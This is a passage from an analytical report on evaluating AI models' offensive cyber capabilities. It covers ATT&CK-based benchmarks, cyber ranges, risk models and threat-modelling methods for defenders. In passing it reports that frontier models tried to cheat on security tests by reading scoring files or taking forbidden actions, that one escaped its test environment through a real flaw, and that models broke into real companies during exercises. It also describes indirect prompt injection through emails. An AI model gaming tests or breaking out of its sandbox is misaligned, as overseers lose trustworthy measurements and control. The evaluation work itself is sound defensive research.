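Wi-Fi did turn out to have serious flaws of these kinds. In August 2001, a few months after the thesis, researchers published a way to recover the secret key of WEP, Wi-Fi's original encryption, and free tools soon automated it. Part of the problem was a failure of randomness, because WEP combined its key with values that were too short and too predictable. In 2003, other researchers showed that an attacker could easily disconnect users with forged messages. This was a failure of validation, because the equipment did not check who had sent the messages. From 2005, thieves broke into the retailer TJX through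 weakly protected shop Wi-Fi and stole at least 45 million card numbers.

This supports Lough's general claim that a new system would repeat old mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that his taxonomy predicted particular attacks. Researchers at Berkeley had already publicised problems with WEP's repeated values in early 2001, so the weakness in randomness was known before he finished. His categories are also so broad that almost any later flaw would fit one. Lough held that all computer attacks could be broken down into these categories, so no attack could be evidence against the scheme.

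The four conditions still work well as questions to ask about a new product. OpenClaw's open control panels were a failure of exposure. According to MITRE, the agent also stored its user's commands and web text in the same memory without recording how far to trust each (a failure of validation) or setting an expiry date (a failure of deallocation). Someone using a taxonomy from 2001 could have found both problems before the first attack on OpenClaw. They would also have found many flaws that no criminal would bother to exploit, and they could not have used the taxonomy to decide which to fix first.

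## What can a taxonomy-based test of AI misuse show, and what can it miss?

A test built from ATT&CK can show which listed techniques an AI model can explain or carry out, and how the model compares with others. It can't rule out methods outside the list, and it doesn't reliably show whether the model could combine techniques into a whole attack. By late 2026, the most informative results came from tests that gave a model a goal and let it work out the steps.

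### From an entry to a score

Designers turn a catalogue into a test by picking some entries, writing a task for each, running the model on the tasks and reporting the share it passed, often grouped by tactic. MITRE has long used a similar process to test security products. The *Methodology Overview* from MITRE Engenuity, a foundation MITRE set up, describes how testers choose a known threat, write a plan for imitating it and carry out its techniques in a logical order. They also perform the same technique in different ways.

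Writing the tasks takes the most judgement, because one entry can become very different tasks. A multiple-choice question reproduced by Stanford AIMS Lab asks for ATT&CK's identifier for System Information Discovery. The right answer comes from ATT&CK's list for mobile devices. The main list has a technique of the same name, but its identifier is different and wasn't among the options. A model could easily fail this question and still be good at finding out what kind of computer it is using.

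*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) instead tested a taxonomy entry through practical work. In one task, based on a technique for taking over someone's existing connection to another machine, the model had to retrieve hidden text from a remote service. A coverage report could count this task and the question about identifiers each as one technique tested. Amazon separated the two kinds of evidence in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), using a set of questions to test security knowledge and 40 practical challenges to test problem-solving.

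### Requests for help and simulated networks

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's test of whether models would help with an attack if asked. Security engineers wrote fragments of requests, some naming attack methods from ATT&CK. They combined the fragments and used a language model to vary the results, producing 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories of attack. Each model answered every prompt three times. A pattern search picked out the refusals, and two other language models judged whether the remaining answers would help an attacker.

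The researchers' system flagged 53% of the answers across seven models as helpful. They checked 465 answers by hand and found that 94% of the flagged answers were truly helpful, and that the system had caught 84% of the helpful ones. If these rates held for all the answers, the true share was closer to 59% (0.53 × 0.94 / 0.84).

This score mixes willingness with ability. A developer could lower it by training the model to refuse more often, but someone who got round the refusals would have the same help as before. The judges only read the answers, so code that looked useful could count even if it didn't work. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested single requests, so a model couldn't improve its code over several rounds, and that they didn't check whether the answers could be combined into a full attack. Meta's later *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) came closer to real use by studying people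 doing hacking tasks with an AI model's help and by simulating attempts to deceive a victim.

MITRE's own framework, OCCULT, covers both what a model knows and what it can do. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presents three sample benchmarks, the simplest of which is a multiple-choice test about attack scenarios. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* reports that the short version of this test had 30 questions on 44 techniques. That was about 7% of the 656 entries in ATT&CK's main list at the time. DeepSeek-R1 answered all 30 questions correctly, and 91.8% of a longer set of 183.

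In another benchmark, the model types commands into CyberLayer, a simulated network. One task was to spread to other machines without being noticed. Meta's Llama 3.1-70B took 8 steps and left 32 traces that a defender might find, while Cohere's Command R+ took 34 steps and left 200. A pass-or-fail score would not show this difference, which could determine whether a real victim noticed in time. Marissa Dotter of MITRE told *Infosecurity Magazine* that the team wants to measure whether a model succeeds, how well it performs the task, and how visible it is to defenders.

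These scores are all out of date because the models tested are far behind those of late 2026. The test designs matter more, since people still build tests in the same ways.

### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

Google DeepMind tried to pick tasks by how much they would matter to an attacker. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and Google's records of break-ins. From these they chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. They divided the attacks into the seven phases of the Cyber Kill Chain and used ATT&CK for the individual techniques.

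They then looked for the phases that cost attackers most. Ten of Google's security experts estimated how much work a typical colleague would need to repeat 13 famous attacks, including NotPetya and SolarWinds, without AI. The researchers converted the days of work into dollars and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

Weaponization, the preparation of malware or other means of attack, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Installation took about 3%. If a model did all the weaponization without using any of the attacker's resources, an average attack would need about a third fewer resources, while doing the same for installation would save very little. A test that gives every technique equal weight would treat the two as equally important. The resource estimate also understates how much a model could help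 a criminal who couldn't have prepared the attack alone, however much they spent.

DeepMind tested the bottlenecks with 50 private tasks from Pattern Labs (now Irregular). An experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash model could run up to 30 commands per task. It solved 11 of the 50 tasks, including 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and attribution but only about 6% on exploiting flaws. It often made simple mistakes in its commands or kept trying small variations of an approach that had failed.

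Irregular tested much newer models in 2026, and its isolated tasks fall into the same three types that DeepMind used. The figures in the table come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which compares two OpenAI models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
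| Isolated tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench: whole attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: challenges on real systems | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

The older model was weakest at exploiting flaws, while the newer one got a perfect score in that area and was weakest at evasion. The tasks differed between the two years, so we can't measure the change precisely. But a company that had planned its defences around the models' weaknesses in 2025 would have been badly prepared for the models of 2026.

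Choosing tasks by what people find difficult has a more basic problem. Irregular grouped the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, yet GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard ones and 30% of the medium ones. What makes a task hard for a human expert may not make it hard for a model. DeepMind's estimates also start from attacks that people found worth carrying out. An attack that would have taken a human team 50 years of tedious work wouldn't appear in the historical record, even if a model could now do it in a week.

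### Tests that set a goal

In a test scored by outcome, the model gets a goal, such as stealing a protected database, and succeeds if it achieves that goal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs several such tests on simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges.

The Last Ones, one of the earlier ranges, has about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The designers built a 32-step attack route into it and, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), grouped the steps into nine milestones to measure partial progress. A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial site.

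Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models found attack paths the range's designers had not planted.

| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
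| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A fault in the test equipment stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). According to Constantin's headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

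With so few runs, the success rates are uncertain. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between three and six in May could be partly luck. Twelve out of twelve is much stronger evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

The Zero Energy result does not mean that the models used unlisted techniques, since a new path through a network can consist entirely of listed steps, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. This kind of test is useful here because success with an unlisted technique would also have counted toward the score.

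Irregular's FrontierCyber applies the same idea to real software and devices. The model gets a security objective without a planted flaw or a set route, and may have to find an unknown vulnerability. GPT-6 Astra found several, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. Another was in a web browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would need a second flaw to exploit it under ordinary settings. Both involved memory corruption, a well-known type of error. The flaws are new and may be very dangerous, but an analyst could probably describe the attacks with existing taxonomy entries.

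Outcome tests also have gaps. AISI's earlier ranges started the attacker inside the network, which left out phishing and other ways of getting in. They also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes tests with an AI attacker and an AI defender, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. These tests are more realistic, but their results depend on how good the defender is, which makes it harder to compare models over time.

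The designers of a range also still choose the goal. If they score only data theft, they could miss a model's ability to do damage in other ways. Before 2019, ATT&CK had a similar gap because it had no tactic for destructive attacks.

### Why step scores do not predict whole attacks

Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all ten is

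0.9^10 ≈ 35%

Now suppose the model can try each step up to three times. It fails a step only if all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.001. The chance of completing the attack becomes

(1 − 0.001)^10 ≈ 99%

So a 90% score on individual steps could go with an attack that usually fails or one that almost always works. Even these two answers depend on the steps and tries being independent, which they often aren't:

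- A model may fail repeatedly for the same reason. If it always succeeds at nine steps and never at the tenth, its average is still 90%, but the attack never works and extra tries don't help.
- Success at one step can go with success at the others. If the model understands the network in 90% of runs and then completes everything, while the other runs fail from the start, the attack works 90% of the time even without retries.
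- A failed try can alert the defenders. If each one has a 20% chance of ending the attack, three tries per step give about 80% rather than 99%.
- A network may offer more than one way in. Two independent ten-step routes, each with a 35% chance, give the attacker about a 58% chance that at least one will work.

The average number of steps a model completes can be a misleading guide to how often it completes a whole attack. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. If it had an independent 69% chance of passing each step, it would complete the whole attack about six times in a million attempts, but it did so in 3 of 10.

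Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18. The overall average of 22 therefore doesn't describe a typical complete run or a typical failed one. The failed runs got only slightly further than Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview differed mainly in that it sometimes got past whatever stopped the other runs.

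Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* makes the related criticism that tests with isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of a real campaign and the dependencies between its steps. For example, an attacker who misses a password in step three may be unable to complete step seven, but in an isolated test of step seven, the designers supply the password.

The tools around a model also affect whether it can join the steps together. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built a toolkit called Incalmo, which turns a model's plans into exact commands. With this help, general-purpose models succeeded in multistage attacks on networks with dozens of machines. Such a toolkit could fix faulty commands like those Gemini produced in the DeepMind tests, without any change to the model.

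A test can also miss changes in what people can do with AI's help. A study by the research organisation RAND found that AI gave people no statistically significant help with hacking tasks. Later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) concluded that agents available in April 2026 had made hacking abilities much more widely accessible, even to people without special expertise. A laboratory that had tested a model only as a chatbot might have missed this change.

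### What a coverage score hides

Descriptions of ATT&CK techniques have been public for more than a decade, along with many tutorials and incident reports, and language models learn from such text. This causes two problems that need different remedies.

A model may have memorised the answers to a test. OCCULT changes the names and addresses in its questions, DeepMind used private tasks, and *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* has 15 original challenges. These precautions are sensible, but a new task may still rely on a technique that the model has read about many times. The result is still valid as a test of misuse, because a criminal can use a method whether the model worked it out or remembered it. However, a high score on listed techniques is only weak evidence that the model can invent new ones.

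It is riskier to conclude that a model lacks dangerous capabilities because it fails every task based on ATT&CK. The model may still be able to do something that nobody wrote a task for. In the Mexican government breach, for example, the attacker had a model read stolen data and used the results to plan further break-ins. ATT&CK barely covers this, so a designer who worked through its entries would probably not have tested it. However, Rodriguez and colleagues show that Google's records of attempted AI misuse already included requests to find sensitive documents in large collections of data. Designers can therefore reduce the problem by working from the original incident records as well as the catalogue.

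Another mistake is to treat full coverage as a sign of safety. Suppose a laboratory writes one task for each of the 706 entries on ATT&CK's main list, and the model passes only 16 of them, or about 2%. The laboratory could truthfully report that its test had complete coverage and that the model failed 98% of the tasks. But the median account in the study by Guru and colleagues used AI for 16 techniques, so the model may still provide all the help an attacker needs if it passes the right 16 tasks.

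A claim of complete coverage can also mean very little. Bhatt and colleagues say their prompts ask for help with "all ATT&CK categories", but they had ten categories and ATT&CK had 14 tactics at the time. Some of the ten may combine tactics. Even so, 100 prompts in a category could concern dozens of techniques or only a few. A coverage figure is hard to interpret unless researchers also report the catalogue's version, the level at which they measured coverage (such as tactics or techniques), and the number of procedures they tested under each entry.

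### What these tests are good for

Attacks are hard to compare, and in SC World's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats*, MITRE's researchers describe offensive operations as closer to an art than a science. A fixed set of tasks at least lets different people repeat the same measurement. AISI used 70 tasks to compare models that anyone can download with the leading closed ones. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model released in June 2026, matched what Claude Opus 4.6 had achieved in February. A government can use this four-month gap to estimate how long it has before a dangerous ability becomes available to anyone, which it couldn't do with a collection of unrelated attacks.

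Tests based on a catalogue can also show where a model is weak. Irregular's evasion score of 52% suggests that defenders still have a fair chance of noticing GPT-6 Astra, and a company can respond by improving its monitoring. A single pass or fail on a whole network would not have shown the company which defences to improve.

Evidence from real misuse gives some support to the way DeepMind chose its tasks. DeepMind's experts identified weaponization as the phase that takes attackers the most resources, and a year later Guru and colleagues found that most of the banned accounts had used AI to develop attack tools. However, people may ask models for code simply because models are good at writing it.

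Step scores and outcome scores can each show what the other misses. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and a laboratory that looked only at this result would not have known how close the model was to solving it. Its scores of 85% and 94% on the isolated tasks in two of the three areas would have been a warning. But the same tasks could hardly show the improvement in GPT-6 Astra, because these scores left so little room for an increase.

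Fixed tests therefore become outdated quickly. Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of security challenges, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert needs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection as well.

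### How a test could record an unlisted method

An outcome test lets a model use an unlisted method, but analysts still have to notice it. If they record only that the model reached its goal, or put every step under the nearest ATT&CK label, the results won't show the new method.

A better procedure would start with a full record of each run. The OCCULT team already collects the model's commands, tool use and reasoning, along with network activity. Two analysts could then separately describe the decisive steps in plain words before consulting ATT&CK. They would then label each step using a fixed version of ATT&CK, with "none of these" as a permitted answer. They would also note how specific each match was, since a step that fits a technique but none of its sub-techniques may be a new variant.

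The record should also include the order and timing of the steps, the failed attempts and any decisions a person made. Most of this would fit into Attack Flow, the MITRE centre's format for sequences of actions.

The laboratory could also check whether its analysts are able to recognise an unlisted method. It could remove 20 entries from their copy of the catalogue and give them recordings of attacks that use those techniques. If they marked 12 of the 20 as unlisted and forced the other eight under broader labels, their detection rate would be 60%. If they then found three unlisted methods in the real test, the best estimate of the true number would be 3 / 0.6, or five. (These numbers are invented, and the analysts might remember some of the missing entries.)

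Some apparent discoveries will be tricks that work only in the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that when AISI looked for cheating in its security tasks, all five leading models it examined had tried shortcuts or forbidden actions. A defender learns nothing about company networks when a model reads the answer from a badly protected scoring file. But when a model breaks out of its test environment through a real flaw, the method matters outside the test, as OpenAI found in the Hugging Face incident. Analysts should therefore try the method on a separate, isolated system before they dismiss it or count it as a discovery.

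Laboratories can't publish everything they find. Irregular left out the technical details of the new vulnerabilities GPT-6 Astra found because people may still be using the affected systems. A laboratory could still report how many methods it saw that the taxonomy doesn't list, which tactic each one served and whether existing detection rules caught it. It could give the technical details privately to the companies that need to fix the vulnerabilities.

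It could not expect an ATT&CK entry in return, because MITRE's current rules exclude methods that have worked only in a laboratory. This rule has already affected MITRE's own researchers. Gianpaolo Russo of the OCCULT team told Infosecurity Magazine that his group had built a prototype nearly identical to LAMEHUG, malware that uses a language model to generate its commands. When the group first prepared its talk on this kind of attack, no one had publicly documented a real case, and Russo worried that the audience would think it was science fiction.

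## How can a threat model allow for techniques nobody has listed?

A threat model describes who might attack a system, how they could do it and what damage would follow. Companies use threat models to choose defences, and AI developers use them to decide whether a model is safe to release. Many modellers take their list of attack methods from ATT&CK. If they add nothing to it, they in effect assign every unlisted method a probability of zero, which is hard to defend.

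Modellers can give unlisted techniques an explicit share of the risk. They can also start from the system they want to protect and look for defences that work whatever technique the attacker uses.

### From a coverage map to an estimate of risk

The most common threat model built on ATT&CK is the coverage map, a copy of the matrix in which a security team colours green each technique for which it has a detection rule. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, proposes a finer measure. Her team at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense counts "implementations", the distinct ways of carrying out a technique. For example, an intruder can schedule a program on a Windows computer with a command-line tool, with a PowerShell script or by changing the Registry directly. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, the company's coverage is 2/8, but its map shows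 the technique in the same green as if the rules detected all eight.

This figure is less misleading, but the eight ways come from ATT&CK's own examples and from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small tests that imitate attacks. A company that scores 8/8 could still miss a ninth way that nobody has recorded.

AI developers need to estimate how much harm a model could add, which a coverage map doesn't show. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, advises them to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the techniques and the likely damage. It suggests finding the worst cases by studying past disasters such as NotPetya, consulting experts and holding workshops. Studying past disasters will mostly turn up methods that are already listed, so an unlisted one would probably have to come from the experts.

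*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that few published risk models explain how AI's hacking abilities might cause harm. It offers one for worms, which are self-spreading programs like WannaCry.

### SaferAI's nine models

SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, has made one of the most detailed attempts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to espionage by a leading state. For each they estimated the expected damage per year:

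number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They used ATT&CK's tactics as the steps of an attack. The attacker has to get through every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each step, given success at the one before. The table shows their estimates for criminals who attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, without useful help from AI.

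| Step | Most likely chance of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and Control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Murray and colleagues assumed about ten criminal groups of this type, each making 200 attempts a year, or roughly 128 successful attacks in total. They put the share of victims who pay at about 30%, or 38 payments. The full model repeatedly draws random values from the ranges, so it produces a spread of possible losses rather than a single figure.

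To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine security experts how each number in the ransomware scenario would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular hacking challenges. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. The estimates suggested that the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. But in the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected far larger increases than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

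The estimates are also out of date. The "current" AI in the study could solve 55% of the tasks in CyBench, and Claude Mythos has since solved all of them. The study also estimated the risks from AI that can do every task in the two sets of challenges it used. Those estimates were higher, and that scenario is now closer to reality.

### Where an unlisted method would enter

A new method might give the attacker another way through a step. The experts estimated Lateral Movement as a whole, so anyone who had unlisted methods in mind could have raised the figure, but we can't tell from the figure whether they did. A modeller could separate the two. Suppose listed methods work 65% of the time and an independent, unlisted one works 10% of the time. The chance that at least one works is

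0.65 + 0.10 − (0.65 × 0.10) = 68.5%

The chance of completing the whole attack then rises from 6.4% to 6.7%, which is hardly worth worrying about.

A method that makes a step unnecessary would matter more. If attackers could reach all of a company's data from the first machine, perhaps through an AI assistant with access to everything, they would not need Lateral Movement. Removing that step's 65% from the calculation raises the overall chance of success to 9.8%, an increase of about half. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps is valid only if attackers need every step in the list.

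Some new methods would not enter the model. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues allowed only one technique for Initial Access, Exploit Public-Facing Application, so a group that invented another way in would be outside the scenario. They also chose scenarios partly because such attacks had been common. An attack that nobody has tried has zero attackers and zero attempts in the baseline, so multiplying by any effect of AI still gives zero. They acknowledge that entirely novel threats would need "a different risk modeling approach".

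A threat model can start from the damage instead of a list of techniques. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* starts from a loss of $100 billion and estimates that causing it would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far. The analysts then worked back to two ways of causing such a blackout, either destroying important equipment or setting off a spreading blackout and keeping it going. They found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make the attack possible, and thought the main constraint was operational. An analyst who works this way can include methods that nobody has used, but still has to think of the routes to the damage.

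### How AI developers define cyber risk

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities would lead them to add safeguards. The table paraphrases four of these frameworks as they stood in 2025. The companies revise them often.

| Developer | Ability of concern in cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (April) | "High": automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws. "Critical" includes devising and carrying out novel attack strategies from a general goal |
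| Google DeepMind (September) | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Meta (February) | Includes automatically breaking into a company network that follows best security practice |
| Anthropic (May) | No formal threshold, but a commitment to keep assessing whether models could greatly help with sophisticated attacks |

All four describe what an attacker could achieve with the model and don't depend on a list of techniques, so an unlisted method would count. OpenAI's highest level explicitly mentions novelty. But the developers still need tests to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and the broad definitions won't help much if their evaluators try only listed techniques.

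Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*: such frameworks set thresholds for a model's abilities rather than for risk. They contrast this with US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. That rule applies whether or not anyone has seen the failure before. An AI developer could adopt a similar limit on expected damage, but would then have to estimate the damage from unlisted methods.

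### Putting a number on unlisted methods

Suppose a company estimates that listed methods give it a 4% chance of a serious breach each year. If a share *u* of serious breaches uses unlisted methods, the listed ones account for the remaining 1 − *u*, so the total is

4% / (1 − *u*)

| Share using unlisted methods | Risk from listed methods | Risk from unlisted methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0% | 4% |
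| 1 in 20 | 4% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 4 | 4% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 4% | 4% | 8% |

(These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores the small chance of two breaches in one year.)

If AI raised unlisted methods' share of the risk from one in twenty to one in four, the risk from those methods would grow more than sixfold, but the total would rise by only about a quarter. If AI instead doubled the risk from listed methods and left the risk from unlisted ones unchanged, the total would be 8.2%. For this company, faster and cheaper versions of familiar attacks would be the bigger problem. The AI-enabled intrusions of 2025 and 2026 were mostly of that kind, so it would be a mistake to cut spending on ordinary defences to prepare for exotic attacks.

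This conclusion could change if breaches by unlisted methods did more damage. If one cost three times as much as an ordinary breach, perhaps because nobody noticed it for months, the 1.3% would add about as much expected loss as the whole 4%.

The unlisted share can also rise because the company has reduced its risk from listed methods. If it halved that risk and the 0.2% risk from unlisted methods stayed the same, the unlisted share would nearly double, to about 10%, while the total risk fell to 2.2%. A company should therefore track the risk from unlisted methods as well as their share.

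No existing record directly measures the share of intrusions that use unlisted techniques. Google's reviewers judged 2 of 58 zero-days in 2021 to be novel, but most intruders don't use zero-days. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts found no unlisted technique. When a search of *n* independent cases finds nothing, a common rule puts the true rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is about 0.4% here. But this assumes that the researchers would have recognised every unlisted technique. If they would have recognised only one in ten, the limit is about 4%. The study also had no category for such techniques, and it counted accounts rather than breaches.

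Analysts could get a better estimate by labelling each year's serious breaches using the catalogue as it stood that January, then counting those that used a method it lacked. They would have to revisit the count a few years later, since some breaches are discovered late. They would also need to decide in advance how different a method must be to count as unlisted.

Until someone does this, a company could ask experts. In SaferAI's procedure, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values and a level of confidence, then discusses the answers with the group and guesses again. Murray and colleagues checked whether the experts who were furthest from the group's average also gave the widest ranges, as they should if they allowed for being wrong. Some did and others barely did (the correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8). The resulting share would be rough, so the company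 could try both one in twenty and one in four, and look for better evidence only if they led to different decisions.

### Methods that start from the system

An analyst can also look for new attacks by studying the system under threat. Suppose a company has an AI assistant that reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices.

STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, is a list of six things that can go wrong: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team using it draws a diagram of the system, marks each boundary where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, and considers the six problems for every component. A supplier's email crosses such a boundary, so the team would ask whether its sender could gain powers that only staff should have. That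 question could lead them to discover indirect prompt injection even if they had never heard of it.

STRIDE is best at catching old methods used on a new target, but it can also reveal a new technique because its questions are about effects. Its main drawback is the time it takes. With six questions about each component, a system with 20 components requires 120 questions, most of which reveal no threat, and the team has to repeat the work when the system changes. STRIDE can also miss an attack that combines components in a new way, because each component may look safe by itself.

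Attack trees, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, are better for finding new combinations of known steps. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top, such as "the company pays a criminal", divides it into ways of achieving it, and then divides those again. A branch may require every step below it or only one. Attack graphs are similar but cover a whole network, and software builds them by using the network's layout and known flaws to find routes an intruder could take. Either method can reveal a route that no attacker has used, but only if somebody has already put the individual steps into the tree or the software.

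SaferAI's researchers considered attack trees but decided against them because a tree for one network would not represent other networks, data on particular set-ups is scarce, and experts would have to estimate too many probabilities. The first objection doesn't apply to a company modelling only its own network, but the other two do. The company can still use a tree to find attack routes without estimating their probabilities.

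Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, in safety engineering for accidents in which every part works as designed. She and others later adapted it to security. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and map who or what controls each action. They then ask whether an action would be dangerous if someone took it, failed to take it, took it at the wrong time or continued it for too long. Paying an invoice is dangerous if the supplier's bank details changed an hour ago, whether the cause was a criminal, a software fault or the assistant's own mistake.

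STPA is the most promising of these methods for new goals and for intrusions that nobody intended, because it doesn't require an adversary. Anthropic's models broke into real companies during security exercises in 2026. An analyst who asked what would make it dangerous to start such an exercise could have answered "a test network that can reach the internet" without predicting anything about the model's behaviour. But STPA takes a lot of time from people who know the system well, and it doesn't produce probabilities for a risk model like SaferAI's.

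### Defences that many methods must pass

Some defences work against attacks that nobody predicted. In the invoice example, the company could require an employee to call a supplier, on a number already on file, before anyone changes the supplier's bank details. This would stop a fraudulent change whether the attacker used a forged email, a stolen password or a prompt injection. It would also slow down legitimate changes, and if employees began to skip the call, the company would lose this protection against all three.

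Security specialists call such places choke points. Security Boulevard (2026) applies the idea to ATT&CK and argues that techniques many different attacks depend on deserve extra attention, whichever threats a company faces. Defenses at a choke point can catch a new technique, variant or combination, as long as the attacker still has to pass through it.

In one real example, the hacking group Volt Typhoon got into the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, through a firewall flaw that had been known for a year, and stayed unnoticed for over 300 days. According to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a news article about the attack, the utility had separated its office network from the one that runs its equipment, which kept the intruders away from the equipment. The separation worked even though the utility had failed to detect what the intruders were doing. This is only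 one case, however, and intruders who wanted to stay hidden may not have tried very hard to reach the equipment network.

The experts that Claude simulated for SaferAI also described properly separated networks as a barrier that AI could not overcome, however capable it became. They said much the same of offline backups. These are a language model's opinions from 2025, and the claim about networks depends on how well they are separated. In December 2026, two of OpenAI's models found routes its designers had not planned through a well-defended simulated network. A software barrier may contain a flaw that a model can find. A disconnected backup disk is safer, but somebody has to keep it up to date.

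### Detection that survives a change of tool

Detection rules can also depend less on the attacker's exact method. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a MITRE project that builds on David Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain". Bianco's idea was that attackers can easily replace a file or an internet address but find it much harder to change how they behave, so detecting their behaviour causes them more trouble.

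The Center for Threat-Informed Defense sorts the evidence used in detection rules into five levels, by how hard it is for an attacker to avoid leaving it. A rule that matches the usual command for scheduling a program fails if the intruder uses another tool, but a rule based on the record Windows makes when it creates a scheduled task would still work. This difference matters more now that a language model can write a replacement tool in minutes.

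The drawback is false alarms, because administrators and ordinary software often schedule tasks. Feffer therefore scores each rule on precision as well as how hard it is to evade. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* adds ways to judge intent from context and from techniques that occur together, so that an analyst might ignore a new task on its own but investigate one that follows a suspicious login. Such rules catch new variants and, with enough context, perhaps some new combinations, but not an intruder who finds a way to avoid scheduled tasks.

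### Shortening the lag

Unlisted techniques would matter less if they were listed sooner. The best way to shorten the delay depends on whether most of it comes before or after a case becomes public. Nearly all of the delay came before that point for forged sign-in tokens, while most of it came afterwards for the breach of Mexican government agencies.

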